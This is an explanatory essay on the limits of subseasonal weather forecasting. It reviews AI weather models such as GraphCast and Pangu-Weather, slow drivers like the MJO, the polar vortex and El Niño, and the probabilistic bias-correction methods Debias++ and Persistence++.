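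The existence of such states could still matter for Lorenz's limit. GraphCast's one-degree grid is far too coarse to include thunderstorms. If errors from thunderstorms spoil the whole atmosphere within two weeks, no starting state on this grid should lead to an accurate forecast for day 30. Vonich and Hakim found dozens that did. They checked the forecasts against a reconstruction of the real weather, whereas a twin experiment compares a model run only with another model run. They suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large-scale weather. If GraphCast's errors grew as they do in the atmosphere, these results would be strong evidence that large weather patterns are predictable for a month.

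Another possible explanation is that the fitting procedure finds tiny changes to the starting state that push the forecast towards the weather that occurred, whether or not they bring that state closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim estimate that errors in GraphCast double about once a day. At that rate, a small change grows about a billionfold in 30 days, which makes the forecast easy to steer when the actual weather is already known. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments became so fine that Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic.

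The researchers give several reasons to think they were correcting real errors. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average they strengthened the overturning circulation of the tropics, which other research suggests is too weak in ERA5. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the work for 12 dates with a different reconstruction of past weather. The starting state also contains only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to match, too few to store a copy of that weather.

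Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, because a better estimate of the real atmosphere should improve any good model's forecasts. Pangu-Weather improved most on day 4, when its error fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Part of the gap has technical causes. For example, GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them. But they accept that many of the adjustments compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

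### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig had already found a reason to doubt AI models on this question. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), they started Pangu-Weather and ICON from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. The differences grew extremely fast in ICON for the first few hours and then more slowly, whereas in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly from the beginning. After three days, the difference kinetic energy in Pangu-Weather was too small by five orders of magnitude, so typical wind differences were a few hundred times too small.

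When the starting differences were as large as today's real uncertainty, the two models gave roughly the same results. This is why an AI model can forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect. As Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explained, errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the effect hardly matters for everyday forecasts. But it matters a great deal for the intrinsic limit, which depends on what happens when those errors become tiny.

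In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast. In physics-based models, tiny errors first grow where it is raining, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match between two runs that started almost identically. Gravity waves and the outflow from storms then carry the differences to larger scales. None of the AI models reproduced this sequence. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no fast early error growth, and their results implied that better and better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

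GraphCast did have fast early error growth and an apparent limit of 15 to 17 days. But the growth was unconnected to rain, and Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. It was weaker when they ran GraphCast on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. In two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the same change made the fast growth disappear. Selz and Craig concluded that conventional models are more reliable on this topic, and cited Vonich and Hakim for the opposite view.

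Later tests have mostly supported Selz and Craig. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer AI models that produce ensembles and reported that these also do not reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors well. The evidence is clearest for the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, its runs began too close together and did not spread apart. The other three models began with so much spread at that scale that it had little room to grow, so they were a poor test of how tiny errors grow.

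Vonich and Hakim reply that the missing growth need not be a defect. If small scales have little influence on large ones, a model can leave them out and still predict the large ones correctly. Selz and Craig's comparison can't settle this alone, because it measures AI models against ICON, which could be wrong too.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, avoided the problem by using a system whose true behaviour they knew, a set of equations, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained AI models on data from these equations. In models trained on both kinds of variable at short intervals, errors grew rapidly, as they do in the true system. Models trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately, but their errors grew at only about an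 eighth of the true rate.

Weather data are like the restricted data in this experiment, because they leave out small, fast motions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models learn the average effect of those motions on larger ones without inheriting their rapid error growth. They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version had rapid growth that resembled one, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. (They stop short of calling this the real butterfly effect, partly because the growth did not always begin where it was raining.)

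This weakens the case for a 30-day limit considerably. In the Lorenz system, the model that made better forecasts had the wrong error growth, so accurate forecasts of large-scale weather may not show that a model's error growth is right. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a physics-based model does not prove an AI model wrong.

Vonich and Hakim have since become less confident themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they kept the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings separately for each of 36 dates. With about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one percent of the model's total, the error on day 10 again fell by 86 percent, and with only 1,536 it fell by 71 percent. Changing the starting state and the model together, in any proportion, worked about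 equally well.

A good fit to later weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. It seems unlikely that 1,536 numbers, chosen afresh for each date, fix most of what is wrong with a forecast. A more natural explanation is that they steer the forecast towards a known outcome, but these fits covered only ten days and can't show how much of the 30-day result comes from such steering. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a different adjustment for each day of the forecast, the fit became even closer. They write that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day forecasts as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

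They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The average gain in Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 percent, while the gain in GraphCast from the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 percent. Some of the original adjustments probably corrected real errors, but most of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. The two models also learned from the same ERA5 data and may share its faults. In their earlier paper, Vonich and Hakim had proposed a harder test, which is to start a physics-based model such as ICON from the adjusted states. In such a model, thunderstorms would disturb the forecast from the first day.

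## Observations: slow and recurring patterns that outlast two weeks

Meteorologists have found several patterns in the atmosphere, the ocean and the land surface that link today's conditions to the weather three or four weeks from now. *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal and Beyond*, a 2020 review by Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues, describes most of them.

Some patterns are slow drivers, like the sea temperatures in Lorenz's example, which shift the odds of certain weather for as long as they last. Others are circulation regimes, arrangements of high and low pressure that the atmosphere often returns to, such as a stationary high over northern Europe. A regime may last only a week or two, and it can be hard to predict when it will return. The Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO) and disruptions of the stratospheric polar vortex behave more like slow drivers,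 because each unfolds over weeks in a fairly regular order.

### The Madden–Julian oscillation

The MJO is a band of tropical storms and rain that usually forms over the Indian Ocean and moves slowly eastward, with a cycle of about 30 to 60 days. Water vapour condensing in the storms heats the surrounding air. The heat sets off Rossby waves, which are bends in the winds thousands of kilometres long. These waves travel towards the poles and shift the jet stream, which changes the weather outside the tropics a week or two later.

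Forecasters track the MJO with two numbers, $R_1$ and $R_2$, which measure how closely the day's clouds and winds along the equator match two standard patterns. Together they give its strength $A$ and its position $\theta$:

$$A = \sqrt{R_1^2 + R_2^2}, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(R_2, R_1)$$

As the storms move east, $\theta$ passes through eight numbered phases. Phases 2 and 3 correspond to the Indian Ocean, and phases 6 and 7 to the western Pacific. If a cycle takes 48 days, each phase lasts six days. Storms in phase 3 today would reach phase 6 in about 18 days, and North America would respond between days 25 and 32, which is almost exactly week 4. Real cycles are less regular, and some fade partway through.

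According to Mariotti and colleagues, the effects on North America are strongest when storms are active over one of the two oceans and suppressed over the other. Combined with El Niño or La Niña, the effects may last up to five weeks. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses a statistical forecast for weeks 3 and 4 based only on the long-term trend and the current states of the MJO and El Niño. In winter, this forecast has substantial skill in some regions, mostly after MJO phases 2–3 and 6–7.

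*Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, by de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, cites an intrinsic limit of about five to seven weeks for predicting the MJO. Current physics-based models can predict it 20 to 45 days ahead, depending on the season and phase.

In many models, MJO storms stall at the Maritime Continent, the islands and seas around Indonesia, while real ones usually keep going. In Science News' *Improved three-week weather forecasts could save lives from disaster*, Hyemi Kim, a meteorologist at Stony Brook University, explains that the models produce too much drizzle, which dries out the lower atmosphere and stops the storms from advancing. Kim's team later trained a neural network to correct such errors. Stony Brook University's *Machine Learning May Help Improve Long-Range Weather Forecasting*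 (2021) reports that this reduced errors in MJO forecasts by 80 to 90 percent, averaged over four weeks. Much of the error must therefore have been systematic. A better MJO forecast doesn't guarantee a better forecast for Boston, however, because models also misrepresent the wave trains that connect the MJO to Boston's weather.

The best recent AI model for this range seems to predict the MJO's storms further ahead than the physics-based model from the same centre. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, compared ECMWF's new subseasonal AI model with its physics-based one over 2007–2011, years excluded from the AI model's training. They ran ten-member forecasts from five dates a month. For the part of the MJO index that measures storm clouds, the correlation with observations stayed above 0.5 for 33 days in the AI model and 25 days in the physics-based one. On the full index,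 which depends mostly on winds, the difference in probabilistic skill was not significant after day 12. In both models, the MJO weakened too much as the forecast went on. Five years contain few independent MJO events, so the eight-day advantage could shrink in a longer test.

AI models designed for shorter forecasts do less well. In a March 2012 event that de Burgh-Day and colleagues examined, FourCastNetV2 followed the MJO until about day 17. In GraphCast's forecast, the MJO moved too slowly and died out over the Maritime Continent.

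### The stratospheric polar vortex

In winter, strong westerly winds called the polar vortex circle the pole in the stratosphere, the layer above the one where weather happens. Every other year or so, large Rossby waves rise from below and slow these winds sharply. The air over the pole then sinks and warms within days, which meteorologists call a sudden stratospheric warming. The vortex may slide off the pole or split in two.

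Over the following weeks, the disturbed winds and temperatures move down towards the weather layer and can shift the jet stream. In midwinter the lower stratosphere takes several weeks to recover, because it returns to its normal temperature mainly by gaining and losing heat through radiation. This slow recovery may improve surface forecasts for three to six weeks after the event. Cold becomes more likely in Eurasia and the eastern United States, and wet weather becomes more likely in southern Europe, while eastern Canada tends to be warmer than usual.

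Forecasters can usually predict the warming itself only 10 to 20 days ahead. They therefore gain most from it once it has begun.

Only four warmings occurred in Schloer and colleagues' test period, too few to measure the effect on surface weather, so they studied the warmings that arose inside the forecasts instead. The AI model produced 112 of these and the physics-based model 98. The surface effect was strong in 49 percent of the AI model's warmings and 51 percent of the physics-based model's. If these percentages hold in the real atmosphere, even a forecaster who knows that a warming has occurred has only about even odds of a strong surface effect.

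On average, the stratosphere adds little to forecast skill. When the team gave an early version of AIFS-SUBS extra stratospheric levels, its forecasts for the lower and middle part of the weather layer improved by 1 to 2 percent in the northern winter, and hardly at all in other regions and seasons. But the stratosphere can matter a great deal in individual cases. In forecasts that started on 13 January 2009, half the AI model's runs predicted that month's major stratospheric disruption, and none of the physics-based model's runs did.

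A polar vortex disruption in November 2026 shows how uncertain the surface effects can be. According to Climate.us' *Polar vortex takeover over the ENSO blog* (2026), a large wave from the lower atmosphere slowed the vortex in mid-to-late October and then split it. Netweather's *Weather models confirm earliest Sudden Stratospheric Warming on record* reports that the warming came about 18 days earlier in the season than any other on record.

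According to Muser Press' *Polar vortex faltering weeks earlier than ever recorded* (2026), Cohen said the disruption greatly raised the chance of cold outbreaks in the United States, Europe and East Asia. Grahame Madge of Britain's Met Office thought any outbreaks might be less severe than usual, because Siberia and the Arctic had not yet reached their winter cold. The French weather service called the consequences for France "highly uncertain". All three agreed that the disruption was exceptional, but they could say much less about its effect on the weather on the ground.

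### El Niño and La Niña

During El Niño, the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm. Tropical rain and the heat it releases move east with the warm water. This heating produces Rossby wave trains like the MJO's, but it stays in roughly the same place for months. The waves and a displaced jet stream shift the odds of different kinds of weather across much of the globe. La Niña, the cold phase, moves the rain and heating west. Models can predict the development of either phase with some skill up to a year ahead, though the details and distant effects remain difficult to predict.

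A forecaster looking three or four weeks ahead can usually treat El Niño's phase as known. El Niño is therefore much like the slow condition in the earlier Boston example, where the condition's two phases shifted the odds for a January week.

The 2026 El Niño is among the strongest on record. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), a NOAA bulletin of 12 November, put sea temperatures in the main monitoring region of the central Pacific 2.5°C above normal. It gave about a 60 percent chance that the peak would exceed any since 1950. The Center's *ENSO* (2026) reported that the waters off South America were 5.2°C above normal by the end of the month. The WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) gives El Niño a near-100 percent chance of lasting through January–March 2027 and an 80 percent chance for March–May.

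The weather El Niño brings is much less certain. NOAA's *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* forecasts a warmer North and a wetter South and East, but the November bulletin notes that even a very strong El Niño does not guarantee its usual effects. A disrupted polar vortex can shift the odds for a given week in the opposite direction from El Niño. Skinner (2026), in *Polar vortex breaks down in "sudden" shift that clashes with El Niño*, reported that the vortex disruption would send cold air into the United States around Thanksgiving, despite the warmth expected in the North.

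Timothy DelSole, a climate scientist at George Mason University, led a study that measured how much of this signal a forecast could use. His team compared Climate Prediction Center model forecasts for 1999 to 2010, averaged over days 15 to 28, with the weather that followed in January and July. Inside Science's *Breaking New Ground in Weather Forecasting* (2017) reports that the forecasts had skill for January temperature over 59 percent of North America's land, but for July rainfall over only 9 percent. At best, they did as well as calling a coin flip correctly 67 percent of the time. El Niño accounted for the most predictable part of the winter forecasts, and the MJO for some of the remaining predictable rain and snow.

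AI models that simulate only the atmosphere seem to lose part of the El Niño signal. De Burgh-Day and colleagues tested GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 on 38 years of past weather. In week 3, both models predicted temperatures in the eastern equatorial Pacific less well than a single run of the Bureau's older physics-based model, which includes an ocean. The AI models had been trained on many of the same years, which should have given them an advantage. AIFS-SUBS, which also has no ocean, was significantly worse than ECMWF's physics-based model over the tropical Pacific in week 3, although it was better over Europe and much of Eurasia.

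Global warming is an even slower driver, and Mariotti and colleagues count it as a major source of predictability for temperature. Suppose a place warms by 0.3 degrees per decade. The centre of a 20-year baseline lies about ten years in the past, so a typical week is now 0.3 degrees warmer than the baseline. If Boston's weekly averages have a standard deviation of four degrees, the chance of the warmest quintile rises only from 20 to about 22 percent. At a tropical site where the standard deviation is one degree, it rises to nearly 30 percent, so a forecaster there could beat climatology without looking at the current weather.

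### Soil, snow and sea ice

When soil is moist, part of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. Once the soil dries out, more of that energy heats the air, and the hotter air dries the soil further. A dry spring can therefore raise the odds of a heat wave weeks later. According to Mariotti and colleagues, this helps a forecast only when the atmosphere responds to the soil, soil moisture varies enough to matter, and wet or dry spells in the soil last. The first two conditions hold in "hot spots" such as the Great Plains, the Sahel and much of Australia, but soil tends to stay wet or dry longest in more arid regions, so all three coincide only at certain places and times. AIFS-SUBS has no land model, and Schloer and colleagues expect that adding one would improve its forecasts over land.

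Sea ice may affect winter weather further south. When the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, has little ice, the open water warms the air above it, which reduces the temperature difference between north and south. Researchers have found that in such winters storms tend to move into western Europe instead of towards Siberia, and that severe cold is more frequent in the middle latitudes.

Cohen has worked on a related idea about snow since the 1990s. Nautilus' *A Weather Man Who Reaches for Months, Not Days* (2013) describes how heavy October snow in Siberia helps build a large dome of cold air. The jet stream runs into this dome, slows and begins to meander north and south, which lets Arctic air escape southwards in the following months.

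More recently, Cohen has combined snow with other signs. MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* lists warm water in the Barents and Kara seas and the phase of the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that repeats about every 28 months. In autumn 2025 these signs pointed to a weak polar vortex early in the winter, and Cohen forecast a greater chance of cold in parts of Eurasia and central North America. MIT News also gives Arctic indicators some of the credit for the team's success in that autumn's forecasting competition. That claim needs to be checked separately against how PBC works.

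The evidence for the snow signal is thin. Nautilus reported in 2013 that Cohen had correctly forecast three winters, including a cold one that NOAA had tentatively expected to be mild. But if winters were either cold or mild, one forecaster in eight would get all three right by guessing. Climate scientists disagreed at the time about how well the Arctic signals predicted winter weather.

Part of the difficulty is that each year has only one October. With 40 years of data, a correlation between snow and winter temperature has to exceed about 0.31 to pass the usual 5 percent test for chance. A real effect as large as the one in the Boston example, with a true correlation of 0.3, would pass only about half the time. A researcher who tried 20 useless predictors would expect one to pass by chance.

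A correlation also does not establish the cause. Winds that carry warm air into the Barents Sea can melt ice there while bringing cold air to Siberia, so low ice and a cold winter could both result from the same weather pattern.

The specialists disagreed about causes in November 2026 too. Madge thought El Niño's strength might explain why the vortex broke down so early, and two ECMWF scientists agreed it could have made this more likely. Cohen pointed to a record high-pressure system over Scandinavia and northwestern Russia, a pattern more typical of La Niña years. Cohen also suggested climate change might have contributed, but called this speculation. Siberian snow and Arctic ice may well affect the odds of particular winter weather, but the case for them looks weaker than the case for the MJO, which researchers can study several times a year.

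### Recurring circulation regimes

The best-known regime in the Atlantic sector is the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a seesaw in pressure between the areas around Iceland and the Azores. In its negative phase, the pressure difference is small and the westerly winds weaken, so northern Europe often turns cold. In a related pattern called blocking, a high stays in place for days or weeks and diverts storms that would usually pass through.

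Some weather regimes are more predictable than others. Mariotti and colleagues report that forecasts for Europe up to about two weeks ahead are most accurate during the negative NAO and least accurate during European blocking. ECMWF's ensemble gives reliable probabilities well beyond one week for cold spells that come with the negative NAO. The ensemble's runs also drift apart more slowly in that regime, which suggests that the atmosphere itself is more predictable then. Models can skillfully forecast some large-scale patterns two weeks ahead, and in certain cases further.

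Most of the longer cases seem to depend on something outside the regime. NAO forecasts improve when an active MJO or a stratospheric warming is already present at the start of the forecast. The NAO then transmits the influence of that slower process to Europe's surface weather.

Without such an influence, a regime can be obvious in hindsight but hard to forecast. A persistent ridge of high pressure contributed to the California drought of 2013 to 2016, and researchers have not firmly established why it kept returning. Nearly stationary Rossby waves accompanied the European heat wave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010. Short-lived weather disturbances, which have limited predictability, appear to set off most of these waves, although tropical rain or dry soil may strengthen and hold them in place.

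AI models have had few proper tests on regimes. After a stratospheric warming, AIFS-SUBS produces the expected pattern, with cold, dry weather in northern Europe and warm, wet weather in the south. *WP-MIP* (2026), the plan for a large comparison of AI, hybrid and physics-based models, includes the NAO and the MJO. But its forecasts have no ensembles and run for less than a month, so the comparison can only show whether the models handle these patterns well enough to make longer forecasts plausible.

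### Testing the domino argument

Cohen argues that the atmosphere keeps returning to a few patterns and that one pattern tends to lead to another. The first idea alone gives a forecaster nothing beyond climatology. If the winter atmosphere were always in one of four regimes, each a quarter of the time, and every week's regime were drawn independently, the forecast for three weeks from now would be 25 percent for each, whatever today's regime was.

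Now suppose each regime has a 50 percent chance of lasting another week and otherwise gives way to any of the other three with equal probability. The chance of finding today's regime again after $n$ weeks is

$$P_n = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

This is 50 percent after one week, 28 percent after three and 26 percent after four. Persistence alone barely helps by the start of week 3.

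The succession of weather regimes can help forecasters only if regimes tend to follow a preferred order. If each of four regimes has a 50 percent chance of staying each week, a 30 percent chance of giving way to its usual successor and a 10 percent chance of giving way to each of the other two, then after three weeks the usual successor of today's regime is the most likely, at 29 percent, and the least likely regime has a 20 percent chance. If a regime could only stay or move to its successor, with equal probability, two of the four regimes would share 75 percent of the probability after three weeks. Forecasts based on the order of regimes can therefore beat climatology, but the advantage fades quickly if the order is loose.

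The effect of a slow driver fades much less. If El Niño raised the chance of one regime from 25 to 35 percent for the whole winter, the chance would still be 35 percent in weeks 3 and 6.

A statistical method called a linear inverse model offers a way to look for dominoes in real data. It describes the present state by the strengths of a limited set of patterns, $\mathbf{x}(t)$, and learns from past records how those patterns change over a time $\tau$:

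$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(t+\tau) = \mathbf{G}(\tau)\,\mathbf{x}(t)$$

The diagonal entries of the matrix $\mathbf{G}$ describe how well each pattern persists. The off-diagonal entries describe how one pattern leads to another, as in Cohen's dominoes. The method treats everything else as random noise. According to Mariotti and colleagues, such a model made subseasonal forecasts about as skilful as those of the physics-based models at ECMWF and the US weather service.

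In one version from 2003, the skill of week-3 forecasts of the winds about 10 km up depended largely on how closely the starting state matched combinations of three patterns. These were El Niño, the MJO and the Pacific–North American pattern, a chain of highs and lows stretching from the Pacific across North America. This is the best support here for Cohen's view that a few patterns matter a lot. But it concerns large-scale winds, which are easier to predict than surface temperature or rain, and El Niño and the MJO originate in the tropics, far from the Siberian snow.

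Cohen is right that some weather events tend to lead to others far away. Tropical storms over the Indian Ocean tend to be followed by a shift in the jet stream over North America, and a disrupted polar vortex by cold in Eurasia. These links hold because the process behind them is slow or follows a regular order. Forecasters can rely less on longer chains of events. If each step leads to the next half the time, a chain of three such steps will be completed one time in eight.

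### Windows of opportunity

According to Mariotti and colleagues, windows of opportunity open and close as these drivers come and go. One might open when the MJO is strong over the Indian Ocean or after the polar vortex breaks down, but only in the regions that driver affects. Outside these windows, the best available forecast may be hardly better than climatology. Breeden, Albers and colleagues (2022) also find, in *The spring minimum in subseasonal 2-meter temperature forecast skill over North America*, that subseasonal temperature forecasts for North America are least skillful in spring.

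An average score hides this unevenness. If a method has an RPSS of 0.20 in one week out of five and zero in the other four, its average will be about 0.04. Most users would ignore a method with that average, but an energy company that knew which week was good could use that week's forecast.

Forecasters therefore need to recognize a window in advance. A small spread among an ensemble's runs is one sign, if the spread is a reliable guide to the ensemble's errors. Forecasters can also use linear inverse models to identify some of the more predictable cases, based on how closely the starting state resembles patterns that are about to grow.

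Science News describes two successes from 2019. Forecasters in the Philippines had more than three weeks' warning of the torrential rain that came with Typhoon Kammuri in November, and earlier in the year an experimental set of models predicted a severe US cold snap weeks ahead. These examples show that useful forecasts at this range are possible, but not how often they occur, because few people write about false alarms.

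Some statistical forecasts appear to have skill at times when physics-based models don't. One used only the current state of the MJO to forecast hail and tornado activity over the US Plains, and had skill up to five weeks ahead in favourable cases. Physics-based models had skill for similar quantities only to about two weeks. The difference suggests that the models don't yet capture all the predictability that the MJO provides. However, when researchers test many combinations of MJO phase, season and region, some will look skilful by luck, and there are fewer past events to check each combination against.

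A correction fitted to all past forecasts together usually pulls a model's probabilities towards climatology, because the model had little skill on most dates. This protects users from false confidence, but Mariotti and colleagues warn that it may also leave forecasts too close to climatology during windows of opportunity, when the model has a real signal.

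## How probabilistic bias correction works

PBC takes a weather model's finished forecast and changes only its probabilities. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), the revised version of a preprint by Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, describes two corrections, Debias++ and Persistence++. PBC applies each to the same forecast and averages the results.

The method grew out of adaptive bias correction, which Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues described in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022). That earlier method averages three similar models that need little computing power, and it corrects a single predicted value, such as a temperature, instead of a set of probabilities.

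### Turning model runs into probabilities

For each place and week, PBC first counts the ensemble's runs. If there are $M$ runs and run $m$ predicts the value $\hat y_m$, the forecast probability of a value below $q_k$, the upper edge of quintile $k$, is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_m < q_k]$$

Each run adds 1 to the sum if it falls below the edge and 0 otherwise. Four of these probabilities describe the whole forecast, because the fifth is always 1. PBC can start from either the raw or the debiased version.

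PBC then corrects each of the four probabilities separately, for every place, weather variable and lead time.

### Debias++

Debias++ measures how far the model's past forecasts were from what happened, on average, and adds that gap to the new forecast:

$$F^{\mathrm{deb}}_k = F_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in S}\left(O_{t,k} - F_{t,k}\right)$$

$S$ is a set of $n$ past weeks at the same place and a similar time of year. $F_{t,k}$ is the model's forecast for past week $t$, and $O_{t,k}$ is the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, as in the RPS. Debias++ sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The RPS is a sum of squared errors in these probabilities, so no other constant correction would have given a lower RPS over the past weeks in $S$.

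Suppose the model tends to be too warm in Boston in mid-January. With invented figures for one week, the correction works like this:

| Probability of falling below the upper edge of | Coldest quintile | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This week's forecast | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Average past forecast | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Observed frequency | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
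| Correction | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Debias++ forecast | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The raw forecast gives the warmest quintile a probability of 40 percent. This model gives that quintile 34 percent on average, but such weeks have occurred only 21 percent of the time. Only the six points above the model's average are specific to this week. Debias++ in effect adds them to the observed 21 percent, for a corrected probability of 27 percent.

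If the corrected figures are the true odds, the expected RPSS rises from about −0.05 to about +0.01. The model's slight lean towards warmth was a real signal, but bias had hidden it.

Someone who ignored the model and forecast only the observed frequencies would still score about 0.004, a third of the final score. Those frequencies differ slightly from 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 because the quintile edges for each past week come from the 20 years before it. Where the climate is warming, fewer than one week in five falls in the coldest quintile. Debias++ therefore captures the warming trend as well as the model's errors.

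The example also assumes that the past averages are exact. With $n$ independent past weeks, chance variation in the observed frequencies lowers the expected RPSS by roughly $1/n$. The reduction is about 0.05 with one week from each of 20 years, and about 0.012 with 80 independent weeks, which is still enough to cancel the gain in the example. A wider window around the date includes more weeks, but the model's bias in early December may differ from its bias in mid-January.

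Debias++ draws on the previous 20 years and uses the window that has recently worked best. It can also average forecasts for the same week issued on several dates. Many of the past forecasts must be hindcasts, because the team's archive of ECMWF's real-time forecasts begins in May 2015.

### ECMWF's routine debiasing

ECMWF's own correction, by contrast, moves the quintile edges. If the model's forecasts for Boston average two degrees too warm, and the warmest fifth of observed weeks begins three degrees above the long-term average, the lower edge of that fifth moves to five degrees. A run that predicts four degrees above average then no longer counts as a forecast of a very warm week.

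ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate*, a page in the centre's guide for forecast users, explains where these edges come from. The centre pools its hindcasts for five neighbouring start dates, which gives 1,100 values. Guan and colleagues used nine dates, or 1,980 values, when they reproduced the debiased forecast for their tests. (The guide's own example also lists nine dates, so the difference may be a slip in the guide.)

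This procedure compares the model only with itself. It brings the model's average forecast close to 20 percent for each quintile, whether or not the individual forecasts were accurate. If the model often predicts a very warm or very cold week very confidently and is usually wrong, the debiased forecast will be just as overconfident.

Debias++ does use past outcomes, but only their averages, so it shares this weakness. This probably explains why Debias++ on its own improved on debiased ECMWF by less than Persistence++ did in the preprint's tests.

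### Persistence++

Persistence++ can also change how strongly the forecast follows the model. It is a linear regression with five weights:

$$F^{\mathrm{per}}_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_k + \beta_2 O^{(1)}_k + \beta_3 O^{(2)}_k + \beta_4 F_k$$

$C_k$ is climatology, here the share of weeks starting on the same calendar date in the previous 20 years that fell below the edge. $O^{(1)}_k$ and $O^{(2)}_k$ describe two earlier weeks at the same place. One is roughly the week that has just ended when the forecast goes out, and the other, for a week-3 forecast, is about two and a half weeks before that. $F_k$ is again the model's forecast. For each place and quintile edge, the regression chooses the weights that would have brought its past predictions closest to the outcomes.

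This formula reduces each earlier week's weather to a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it fell below the relevant quintile edge. If last week was very warm, the regression for the warmest quintile uses that fact, but not how warm it was or which winds brought the warmth.

The weight on the model, $\beta_4$, can correct overconfidence. The forecaster in the earlier example gave the five quintiles 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent when the true odds were 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. If this forecaster leaned too far towards cold as often as towards warmth, the average gap between forecasts and outcomes would be zero, so Debias++ would change nothing and the score would stay at about −0.07. Persistence++ could learn a weight of 0.4, which would turn the exaggerated odds into the true ones and raise the score to about 0.05.

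Fitting five weights takes more data than fitting one average, but Persistence++ is fitted to all seasons together. Twenty years provide about 1,000 weeks of data, so chance variation in the five weights should lower the RPSS by only about 0.005, or somewhat more because neighbouring weeks resemble each other.

The drawback is that Persistence++ uses the same weight in every season and state of the atmosphere. Suppose the model's departures from climatology are equally large every week, but right in one week out of five and meaningless in the other four. The best single weight is then 0.2, so in the week when the model is right, Persistence++ keeps only a fifth of the real signal. Mariotti and colleagues warned of this effect on windows of opportunity.

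In the preprint's tests on ECMWF's physics-based model, Persistence++ was the stronger of the two components. It significantly outperformed the debiased forecast for every target except week-4 pressure. It also outperformed Debias++ on rainfall when the team applied both to PoET, a system that uses a neural network to correct ECMWF's ensemble.

Guan and colleagues credit the recent observations for the rainfall result. They may be right, but the weight on the model could also account for some of it. Refitting the regression without the two earlier weeks would distinguish between these explanations, which comparing the two whole components can't do.

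### Projection and averaging

Because PBC corrects each quintile edge separately, the corrected probabilities can be inconsistent. If the probability of falling below the first edge were 0.24 and the probability of falling below the second were 0.22, the second quintile would have a probability of −0.02. PBC fixes this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of numbers that never decreases from one edge to the next. Here it would replace both with 0.23.

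This projection can never make the RPS worse. It moves a forecast to the nearest non-decreasing sequence, which can't take it further from any other non-decreasing sequence, including the actual outcome (a run of zeros followed by ones). In practice, the projection hardly changes the scores because the corrected probabilities are usually in order already.

PBC then averages the two corrected forecasts. If these are $A$ and $B$, the average has the score

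$$\mathrm{RPS}\!\left(\tfrac{A+B}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RPS}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RPS}(B) - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_k (A_k - B_k)^2$$

Because of the last term, the average forecast always does at least as well as the mean of the two scores, and it gains more when the two forecasts differ more. It can still do worse than the better of the two, as with the overconfident forecaster, where the average would score about 0.02 and Persistence++ alone would score 0.05. But nobody knows in advance which correction will do better in a given place and week, and the team found that averaging gave robust gains for every variable and both lead times.

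Averaging also limits how much PBC can reduce a model's departures from its usual forecast. Debias++ keeps these departures at full strength, so the final forecast keeps a share $(1+\beta_4)/2$ of them. If $\beta_4$ were 0.2, PBC would keep 60 percent of the signal in a window of opportunity, but also 60 percent of the false signals in other weeks.

All of this takes very little computing compared with running a global weather model 101 times. A global grid with cells 1.5 degrees wide has about 29,000 cells, so Persistence++ needs about 116,000 regressions, each with five weights, for one lead time of a pressure forecast.

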